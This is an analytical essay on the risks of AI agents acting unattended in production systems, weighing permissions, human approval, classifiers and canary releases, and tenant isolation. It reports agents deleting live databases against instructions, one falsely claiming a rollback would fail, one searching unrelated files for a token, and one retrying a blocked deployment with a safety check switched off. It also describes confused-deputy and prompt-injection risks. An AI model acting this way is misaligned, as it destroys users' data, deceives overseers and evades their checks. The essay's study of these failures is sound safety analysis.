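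Severe outages are a further difficulty. Google's *Lessons learned from two decades of Site Reliability Engineering* advises that the riskiness of a mitigation should scale with the severity of the outage, so an agent that works alone only on minor incidents builds a record of fairly gentle repairs. Even a long and spotless record of that kind is weak evidence about whether the agent should take a drastic step during a major outage, when a fast repair would help customers most.

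People will have to handle those outages, and they may have had less practice. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills artificially, and want engineers to design the safety limits instead. But if agents take over routine incidents, they will pass on the hardest ones to engineers who may not have repaired anything by hand for months. Zelesko wants engineers to keep their knowledge of production, at a more abstract level, and hopes AI can help teach it. A company could also make engineers rehearse outages, though this would use some of the time that agents save.

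The staged approach suits restarts and drains because they recur often and a monitoring program can usually detect within minutes whether they worked. Google's levels do not cover data movement between tenants, where success is harder to detect. If an agent sends one bakery's invoices to the other, no server slows down and no alert fires, so the mistake could enter the agent's record as a success.

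## The case that loose permissions caused the accidents

Some engineers see no need for a special ban on agents. They think the known accidents happened because an agent had access that no person or program should have had, and that companies should fix the access. They recommend *least privilege*, which means giving each identity only the permissions its current task needs. An agent that writes code would then be unable to release it, as would an accountant, because neither needs that permission for its work.

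Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, says in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that, "AI or not", Amazon's tool should not have had so much access without peer review. Tech Trenches' *The $6.3B Binance Hack Started With Familiar Mistakes*, a November 2026 blog post, argues that when a model is involved in such incidents, "the access around it decides how bad it gets".

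In one sense, permissions must have caused the accidents, because an agent cannot delete a database unless something lets it. The claim that loose permissions were the cause is informative only if the agent had more access than its task needed and a careful person with the same access might have done the same damage. The three best-documented accidents support the first condition better than the second.

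### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. Fortune reported that the agent made changes during a declared freeze on code and actions. Lemkin had told the agent eleven times to change nothing, according to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese article that draws on the software company Docker's series about agent accidents.

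The agent was working in development but could also write to the live database. It judged that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix, and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback, and started work on a mode that limits the agent to planning. Lemkin welcomed the changes but thought software built this way was not yet ready for many commercial uses.

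Separate databases would have been enough to prevent the loss, because the agent could not have reached the live one to wipe it. But a careful engineer, even one who confused the two databases, would probably not have started rebuilding tables after being told eleven times to change nothing.

### Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. @IT describes the task as fixing a minor bug. The Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) reports, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Cost Explorer was down for 13 hours.

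Amazon disputed the report within a day. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* sets out both accounts, which differ on four points.

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete the environment | User error: a misconfigured role gave an engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption | A brief event in one service and one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
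| Oversight | The engineer did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Second event | Another outage involved the tool Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

The accounts of the cause are compatible, since Kiro could have chosen the deletion and the misconfigured role could have allowed it. TechTarget notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted a production environment. Amazon's remark about the default does not show whether the engineer had turned off the prompts or approved the deletion when Kiro asked.

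Accounts of the second event are harder to reconcile. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times of at least two production outages in which engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervention. Amazon has publicly called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But according to The Decoder, Amazon also said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both of Amazon's statements could be true if the failure was in an internal system.

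The dispute resumed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's retail site. Fortune (2026) reported that the Financial Times had seen two versions of a briefing document for an internal meeting, and that only the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Amazon replied that one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and none had involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Since no agent changed anything, the incident is weak evidence about unattended agents. But Amazon conceded that its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have, which resembles its diagnosis of the December outage.

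A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the December outage, if the Financial Times is right about what Kiro did. Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access, which helps only if the reviewer notices the problem. The safeguards are reasonably consistent with Amazon's claim of user error, though The Decoder finds it awkward that Amazon added them only afterwards. A company that thought the access was at fault would add mandatory review, and the review applies to people as well as agents.

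Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It could have, but a careful engineer would be unlikely to delete a live service to fix a minor bug. Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. To check that, outsiders would need error rates for work done with and without them.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, came across a mismatched credential during a routine task in the staging environment. The founder, Jer Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

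The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an API token (a key that lets software act on an account), found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to send Railway one delete request. The incident took nine seconds and erased both the live database and the volume's backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

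Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could do anything else. He says every Railway token has full power over an account. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he describes restrict where a program can act, such as in a single project or environment, but do not seem to restrict it to one kind of operation. If the domains belonged to the production environment, a token limited to that environment might still have been able to delete its database.

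The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April, though published accounts disagree. Crane's post of Saturday 25 April dates it to the previous afternoon, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page both give Friday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", which would mean Saturday and does not fit Crane's post.

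They also disagree about how much data PocketOS lost. On the Saturday it was running on a three-month-old backup, and the rental companies had no record of the drivers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive stepping in. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site.

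PocketOS probably lost little or no data permanently, and the main harm was about two days of disruption. Crane and Railway both say the data was recovered, and Crane, who had criticised Railway harshly in public, had little reason to protect it. Abdelwahab says all of the data was recovered. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, but its version matches Crane's first post, from before the recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss", but it is an AI-generated summary.

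The parties blame one another. Crane holds Railway more responsible than Cursor, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions on an old part of the API. The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, criticises both Railway's all-powerful tokens and PocketOS's decision to store one. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

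A token limited to managing domains would have prevented the deletion, and a delay before erasure would have prevented the data loss. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but it immediately erased those deleted through its API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced a week after the accident that the API now had the same delay. The missing delay had already affected another customer, who asked for help in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) after losing a volume around 13 April. A Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was permanent. It is unclear whether a person, a script or an agent had deleted that volume.

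A careful engineer might also have assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, which is the reason the agent gave when Crane questioned it. Live Science warns against reading much into such a confession, since a model produces text from patterns and can produce answers that appease the user. Whatever the agent's reason, it is much harder to imagine a careful engineer searching unrelated files for a key and using it to delete storage that nobody had asked them to touch, as the agent did.

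### Why an instruction is not a permission

Lemkin and Crane had both given their agents instructions that should have prevented these deletions, but they failed because of how a language model receives instructions.

The model receives an instruction as text, along with the task, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier steps, and all of this text influences what it writes next. An instruction can therefore make an action much less likely but cannot rule it out, because the model may misread the instruction, give it too little weight relative to the task, or conclude that it does not apply.

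A permission takes effect outside the model. When an agent sends a delete request, the server checks whether the token sent with it allows deletion, then carries out the request or refuses it. The server never receives the agent's instructions, and nothing the model has read or concluded can change the result of the check. In PocketOS's case, Railway's server received a valid token and a valid request, so it deleted the volume.

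The rule that PocketOS's agent later quoted also had a gap. It prohibited destructive *git* commands, such as overwriting the shared history of the code, unless the user asked for them, but deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Most people would see that the rule's purpose covers both. The agent agreed when Crane asked, but it had already deleted the database.

Crane concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing" and wants the limits built into the API and the tokens. If declaring Lemkin's freeze had also removed the agent's write access to the live database, he would not have had to repeat the instruction eleven times.

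Claude Code's classifier falls between an instruction and a permission. Like a permission, it can block an action after the agent has chosen it, but it decides by interpreting text, as the agent does.

### When an agent inherits unused access

People who want special limits for agents reply that most companies have always had loose permissions, and that most of the time nothing happened because the people who held them did not use them. SC Media's *Why teams must take a least-privileged access approach in the AI era*, an opinion piece, says 96% of employees do not fully use the access they have. An agent that inherits the same access can keep testing it at machine speed. Crane's token was in a file and caused no harm until an agent went looking for a way past an error.

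Abdelwahab similarly argues that agents move faster than people, take more steps, and work from an interpretation of the task that can drift. He says an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, where a person who noticed it would stop and ask for help. He gives no data for this, and it suits Railway to blame the agent. But Railway is also trying to win customers who build with agents, so it has little reason to exaggerate the danger.

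TechRadar's *«Jeg har lekket hemmeligheter»* reports a smaller example from the security company NordLayer. A coding assistant usually took an access token from a project's settings file. When a new copy of the project lacked that file, the assistant read every environment variable on the computer (program settings that often include passwords) and exposed other credentials. An agent in Anthropic's log followed the same pattern when it retried a failed deployment with the safety check switched off.

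The number of tasks matters as well. A company could see many more accidents even if its agents were no more reckless than its staff, because the agents may do far more tasks. As an invented example, suppose an engineer does 500 tasks a year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance on each of trying a stray key. That would happen about once in twenty years. Equally cautious agents doing 20,000 tasks a year would try one twice a year, and if they were ten times as likely as the engineer to do so, it would happen twenty times a year.

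This reply strengthens the case for least privilege, but it counts against giving an agent the same access as its user, as AWS reportedly did with Kiro. If a company wants the same rules for people and agents, the rules have to be strict enough for agents, as with Google's production tools, whose capacity checks apply to both. Otherwise, the company needs to give agents less access than their users have.

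Railway, whose loose permissions drew much of the blame, has adopted both a general safeguard and a ban specific to agents. The 48-hour delay applies to everyone, but Railway also documents that one command, which deletes files from a volume, will not run when an AI agent invokes it. The ban covers only that command, however, and would not stop an agent with a powerful token from sending its own request to the API, as PocketOS's agent did.

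### Accidents since PocketOS

The evidence for the later cases is thinner, often a single person's account. Antipov (July 2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov treats this as a lesson about the dangers of unlimited permissions. Separate credentials for the two databases would probably have prevented it, but people make this mistake too.

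A case from September fits the permissions view even better. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told Claude Code to repair copies of software and leave the originals alone. One test copy contained 614 *junctions*, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the original files. While clearing out an old copy, the agent followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 originals in under two minutes. A competent person could easily have run the same clean-up, and read-only access to the originals would have prevented the deletions in either case. The developer has since deleted the Reddit post behind the story, so the details are hard to check.

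In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that in November, law professor William Baude asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. He recovered them through Dropbox. Baude's case is useful, even though his files were not a production system, because the agent needed to change files to do its job.

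Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security, and a count of accidents doesn't give a rate without the number of tasks agents completed safely. Still, the count suggests the famous cases are not isolated.

### When the task needs the dangerous permission

Least privilege works best when the agent can do its job without the dangerous permission. PocketOS's agent did not need to delete storage to finish a routine task in staging, and Replit's agent did not need the live database during a freeze. The two companies could have removed that access with almost no downside.

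An agent that repairs outages on its own needs permission to change production, and one that releases software unattended needs permission to release it. A company can limit these permissions to certain services or operations, but a permitted action can still be unwise at that moment, because restarting a service requires the same permission whether or not the restart destroys unsaved invoices.

The accidents at Replit and PocketOS are therefore good evidence for removing access that a task does not need, but much weaker evidence that an agent would use necessary access well. The Kiro incident comes closest to a test of this, because the engineers had apparently asked Kiro to change a live service. Amazon's postmortem may show whether a narrower role would have let Kiro fix the bug without letting it delete the environment, but it is internal.

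## Whether a human approver makes deployments safer

The six cyber agencies want a person to approve every high-impact action, whereas Google's engineers expect approvers to stop reading once they have too much to read. Who is right about deployments depends on what "approval" means, because people use the word for three different tasks. An engineer at the invoicing company may click yes when her coding agent asks to run a command, accept the agent's plan for the tax fix before work starts, or read the finished pull request and release it to customers. Only the pull request review approves a deployment, but the best experiment on human approval tested people who were clicking through commands.

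### Approving one command at a time

Anthropic published that experiment in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to compare people with auto mode's classifier. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

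The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
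|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A company that already runs the classifier would gain very little by adding a person who performs like these testers. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, which would cut the share of missed commands from 11.0% to 10.4%. Adding the classifier to that person's review would cut the share from 86.4% to 10.4%.

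The testers did worse than usual on the commands the classifier missed. At their overall rate they would have caught about 16 of the 116, and chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. A command that a model classifies as harmless probably looks harmless to a hurried person too. A human approver would add much more protection if people and the classifier tended to miss different commands.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of that decline may be a selection effect, because people who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Tiredness doesn't explain the whole problem, since testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even near the start.

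In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that alone proves little because most commands are harmless and should be approved. More worryingly, Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either skipped permission checks altogether at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Engineers may not keep an approval gate in place for long if it annoys them.

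Anthropic was testing its own product, and the set-up may have understated how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers had no stake in the code, whereas an engineer who approves a bad command may have to repair the damage to her own customers' data. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how much harmless work the classifier would have stopped, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, accepts that constant prompts wear people out and that auto mode is the better option, but points out that it still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. He would rather find a way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

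Anthropic then studied real use from May to June 2026, taking sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as the deletion of rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

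This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody assigned the sessions at random. Engineers may choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, describes one engineer who does this. Chad Kunsman, who works on cloud systems at the business software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each of the agent's calls by hand. If many engineers work this way, manual sessions will contain more production damage even if manual checking helps. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag in each mode.

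Kunsman is doing what Anthropic still advises for high-stakes production changes. The advice is plausible, since he saves his attention for a few decisions and knows how much harm a mistake would do. But Anthropic's study did not test people under those conditions, so it neither supports nor refutes the advice.

### Judging a plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to think about because it describes the whole task in ordinary language before the work starts, and users make one decision instead of dozens.

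Users may reject a plan for reasons other than danger. The engineer might turn down a plan for the tax fix because it is clumsy or because she has changed her mind about what she wants. Anthropic did not test how many people would notice dangerous steps added to plans, so there is no detection rate for plans to compare with the 13.6% for commands.

Another risk of approving a plan instead of each command is that the agent may meet an obstacle partway and do something the plan didn't include. PocketOS's agent deleted the storage volume only after it ran into an error, so any plan it had shown at the start would probably have looked harmless. Plan approval therefore works best when something else prevents the agent from departing from the plan, such as a token that cannot delete storage.

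### Reviewing a release

Someone other than the author normally reviews a pull request. The reviewer sees the whole change at once, along with the test results, and can spend an afternoon on it. Nobody seems to have repeated Anthropic's experiment using faulty pull requests and reviewers who own the code, so the evidence about releases comes from surveys and company records.

Some of the evidence predates coding agents and concerns approval by people outside the team. DORA is a Google research programme that studies how companies deliver software. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports that its 2019 research found no evidence linking formal approval by a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that reviews proposed changes) to fewer failed changes. Such approval slowed teams down, so they released larger batches less often, and larger batches were associated with more failures.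 DORA recommends review by a colleague during development, backed by automated tests and monitoring.

In *Implementing technology change*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed more than a million production changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected nothing all year. Even so, 3.8% of major changes caused incidents, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The boards may still have helped, because major changes are more complex and teams may drop weak proposals before a board sees them. Emergency changes are perhaps a better test, since firms hurry them through some of the usual approval steps. Of these, 1.5% caused a new incident, slightly less than the rate for other changes, though the FCA suggests that staff may not have logged a new incident when one was already open.

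Both sets of findings suggest that approval from someone not closely involved in a change adds delay but little safety. They don't count against review by a colleague who knows the code. The FCA also found fewer failures at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place longer, so broader oversight may still help.

The best recent evidence on peer review of code comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company roughly reached the goal in the tenth month, when it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

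The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
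| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares understate the change because the total also grew. If the number of pull requests tripled while the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%, the number without human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number approved without comment. This is close to what Papapanagiotou and colleagues predicted for tired reviewers, although a reviewer can also read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment.

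The measures that He and colleagues could check showed no drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. Within two weeks of merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code.

The missing human reviews may not have been catching much, or automated review may have caught what people no longer did. The damage may also not appear in reverts, since a team that finds a rounding error in last month's invoices will usually write a fix and leave the old change in place. He and his colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. They can rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline. Their company also had generous budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, so other companies may fare worse.

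The broader figures in Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* are less reassuring. In records from 22,000 developers, 31% more pull requests now merge with no review, and incidents per pull request have risen by 242.7%. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams. The two increases also don't show that the missing reviews caused the incidents, because the same companies were writing larger changes and producing more of them.

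DORA's own recent work suggests a similar effect, with smaller numbers. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarizes that year's research as finding that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about DORA's 2026 report on returns from AI, says that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% in DORA's model. With that increase, a team that also doubled its output would go from 5 failures in 100 changes to 12 in 200. The post also gives a 242% rise in incidents, but that figure probably comes from Faros and so is not a second measurement.

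Google Cloud (2025), presenting DORA's 2025 findings, blames instability on a lack of strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback. DORA's researchers stress these practices, rather than more human approval, as the remedy. Teams whose systems had loosely connected parts gained from AI, while teams with tightly connected systems and slow processes gained little or nothing.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

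Amazon's retail managers reportedly turned to human approval after repeated site failures. Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March 2026 and 6.3 million in another on 5 March, according to reports collected in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, which said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

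In a reply published on 11 March, Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

Internal documents described in the press may explain how both accounts arose. Canadian Occupational Safety reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of the systems that matter most to shoppers. Engineers had to obtain additional approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. If those rules applied to every critical change, whether a person or an AI wrote it, Amazon could truthfully deny having a rule about AI while still asking for more human approval. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that Treadwell's note promised "controlled friction" in the most important parts of the retail site.

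None of these accounts gives failure rates from before and after the reset, so the episode shows how worried managers responded but not whether the response worked. DORA warns against answering stability problems with more approvals, because the delay leads to larger and riskier batches. That criticism applies less to a temporary rule for 335 critical systems than to a permanent rule for every change. The one incident in which Amazon says an AI tool played a part also gives little support for human checking, because the tool's bad advice went to an engineer before it affected the site, and the engineer followed it.

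### What a canary release catches and misses

The main alternative to a human approver is a canary release with automatic rollback. The new version first handles a small share of the work, say 2% of invoices, while a program compares its error rates, response times and other measurements with those of the old version over the same period. If the new version does worse by more than a set margin, the program rolls it back. Otherwise, the program raises the new version's share in steps until every customer has it.

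A canary release checks the fiftieth change of the day as thoroughly as the first, which a tired reviewer may not. It also shows how the software behaves under real traffic, which a reviewer can only predict. However, it exposes a few customers to each fault first.

A canary can still miss rare faults. Suppose the invoicing company handles 24,000 invoices a day, so a 2% canary handles about 20 an hour, and the new tax code fails on one invoice in 200. The chance that a one-hour canary includes no failing invoice is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. Over a full day, with 480 invoices, the chance falls to about 9%, but the expected two or three failures may not stand out from the usual error rate. A longer canary finds more faults but delays every release, including urgent security fixes. Some faults also depend on the date or the customer, and a canary that runs on a Tuesday will not reveal what happens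 when the bakeries close their books at the end of the month.

Other faults trigger no alarm however long the canary runs. If the new code rounds tax the wrong way, it produces a valid invoice whose total is off by a cent. No request fails and no server slows down, so the pipeline releases the change to everyone. A release that weakens a password check would also go unnoticed until somebody exploited it.

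A canary release can only limit the damage from a version that corrupts stored data or drops the filter that separates tenants' data, because rollback cannot restore overwritten invoices or make leaked prices secret again.

A human reviewer is best at catching several of the faults that a canary misses. Someone who knows the tax rules can spot wrong rounding in a one-line change, and may well notice a missing filter. But she is unlikely to predict that memory use will climb for two hours under real traffic, which a long enough canary would reveal. A reviewer and a canary should therefore complement each other far better than the testers and the classifier did in Anthropic's experiment. Neither DORA nor the FCA compared the two safeguards directly, so this is an inference from how they work.

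The case for requiring a human approver is therefore weak when a change's faults would soon show up in the measurements and a rollback would fully undo them, because a silent approval would add almost nothing. The case is much stronger for changes to how the software calculates money, who can see which data, and what it writes to storage. Even then, the company needs a reviewer who reads the change, and the fall in commented reviews from 39% to 21% shows how easily a company can keep requiring approval while reviewers read much less.

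### Who the rules allow to approve

Some companies cannot decide this on safety grounds alone. DORA describes *segregation of duties* as a common regulatory requirement, under which someone other than the author must approve a change so that no individual controls the whole process. DORA considers peer review enough to meet that goal if it is recorded in the team's development platform, but companies have often adopted more burdensome approval processes. Yates, in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, notes that some set up boards to comply with regulations such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* describes large banks that still hold board meetings to approve releases after a decade of investment in faster delivery.

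The rules are less specific than those boards suggest. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires documented approval by authorised parties for changes to production systems that handle card data. It also requires companies to review their own software before releasing it. If people review it by hand, the reviewer must be someone other than the author, and management must approve the result. The condition implies that a company may use automated tools for the review, but an authorised party would still have to approve the change.

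The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed in the United States to assess their internal controls over financial reporting. It does not mention code review, but auditors examine how a company controls changes to the software behind its accounts, and they commonly look for evidence that the person who writes a change cannot release it alone.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their systems in a controlled manner. A supporting regulation requires the function that approves a change to be independent of those that request and implement it.

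None of the three expressly specifies whether a program may be the approver, so the answer depends largely on what an auditor or supervisor will accept. *Automated Change Management* (Paul, 2022) describes how Morgan Stanley used data from the development process to assess the risk of each production change, so that changes could be approved automatically. That is one bank's practice and not a legal ruling, and in 2022 the approver was almost certainly an ordinary program that applied rules people could inspect in advance.

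These rules are harder to apply to a language model, first because it is unclear who counts as the author of a change. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for the tax fix and then approves the agent's pull request. She has both started the change and let it through, which segregation of duties is meant to prevent. A company could call the agent the author and the engineer an independent reviewer, but the cautious reading is that she is also an author and someone else should approve the change.

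The same doubt arises when one agent reviews another's work. If Copilot both writes and approves a change, the record will contain two entries, but an auditor could reasonably ask whether anyone independent approved the release.

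## Whether agents can move data between tenants safely

Data movement between tenants should be treated more strictly than deployments or repairs for two main reasons. First, a company can roll back a faulty release or restart a service that an agent wrongly stopped, but it cannot undo the disclosure of one customer's records to another. Second, the harm falls on somebody who never accepted the risk. If an invoicing company's agent answers one bakery's question with another bakery's records, the company chose to use the agent and the first bakery got a quick answer, but the second bakery may not know the agent exists.

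### When customers want their data moved

Customers and support staff sometimes have good reasons to move data between tenants. If one bakery buys another, the new owner will want both sets of invoices in a single account. A support worker may want to copy a customer's settings into another account to reproduce a fault. An accounting firm that works in the accounts of forty shops might want to copy one shop's tax codes to the rest.

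*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes a real hotel-management system with customers like the accounting firm. Most users can see only a few hotels, but a "portfolio operator" has one login for a whole group of them.

These needs call for different permissions. A merger needs one large copy, which both owners can approve in advance. Support work mostly involves reading one tenant's data at a time and rarely requires writing any of it into another tenant's space. The accounting firm may read all forty shops' books, but each shop expects its figures to stay out of the others' files. Permission to read two tenants' data therefore doesn't include permission to move data between them, but most access controls check only read permission.

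### How a system keeps tenants apart

Giving each tenant a separate database provides the clearest isolation, because a query to one bakery's database cannot return invoices stored in another's. But an agent with the passwords to both databases can still copy data from one to the other.

When tenants share tables, the system has to filter every query. It usually does this in four steps:

1. The user logs in, and an identity service issues a signed token that includes the user's tenant.
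2. The server checks the signature, which would no longer match if anyone had altered the tenant.
3. The server passes the tenant to the database for the length of the session.
4. A row-level rule in the database adds a condition to every query, so that it returns only that tenant's rows.

A programmer can also put the filter in the application, which is easier to set up but weaker. Baig and colleagues built a module that adds the filter to every query and crashes if a tool tries to send an unfiltered one. The database account that the module uses can still read every row, so any code that bypasses the module can reach every tenant's data. When the database does the filtering, such code gets an error instead. The hotel system filters in the application because filtering in the database requires a change to the production database.

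Speed is not a good reason to choose the application's filter, which is weaker than the database's. In a test with a login covering 20 tenants, a query took about 10 seconds with the application's filter and 1.5 seconds with the database's. The gap depended on a missing index, so it may be smaller on other systems.

The filter also has to cover every table a query touches. The hotels share a guest registry, so a booking at one hotel can point to a guest record that another hotel created. In the worst case that Baig and colleagues audited, 15.72% of rows crossed between tenants in this way. A query that filtered the bookings but not the guests would disclose many guests' names and contact details, even without an agent or attacker.

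### The confused deputy

In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used its own authority for someone who lacked it. The six cyber agencies warn of the same problem in agents.

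An agent can easily become a confused deputy if the company runs it under one service account that sees every tenant. If two bakeries are tenants, the owner of one cannot open the other's records, but the agent answering her question can. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) lists this among the main weaknesses of shared agent systems, in which agents call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's. Giving the agent its own identity, as Google does, helps only if that identity's access is limited to the customer the agent is serving.

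Baig and colleagues argue that a language model makes a worse deputy than a compiler, for three reasons. First, it holds more authority than the request needs and chooses which part to use. Second, its choice can differ from one run to the next, so testing cannot rule out an error. These two reasons are enough for an honest mistake to happen without an attack. Third, the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, which leaves it open to prompt injection through an email or a supplier's PDF.

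The mistake is especially easy to make when the model has to supply a tenant identifier in a tool call. Suppose the accounting firm's agent is working on shop 118 and requests the invoices of shop 181. The server confirms that the firm's login covers shop 181 and returns the invoices. That check would be enough for an ordinary program, which takes the number from its code or from the user's screen. When the model supplies the number, the server cannot detect that the user meant a different shop.

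Anything the system reuses between customers can also carry data across:

- **Conversation memory.** An agent that handles tickets from several customers and keeps its history may use an earlier customer's details in a later answer. Arceo and Narsing warn that systems often keep this text without rechecking permissions at each turn.
- **Database connections.** Programs reuse open connections to save time, and a connection may still have the previous customer's tenant set. Baig and colleagues point out that the resulting leak would involve no incorrect query and leave nothing in the audit trail. They open a new connection for every request instead. That adds about 0.64 seconds, although their slow network route accounts for some of the delay.
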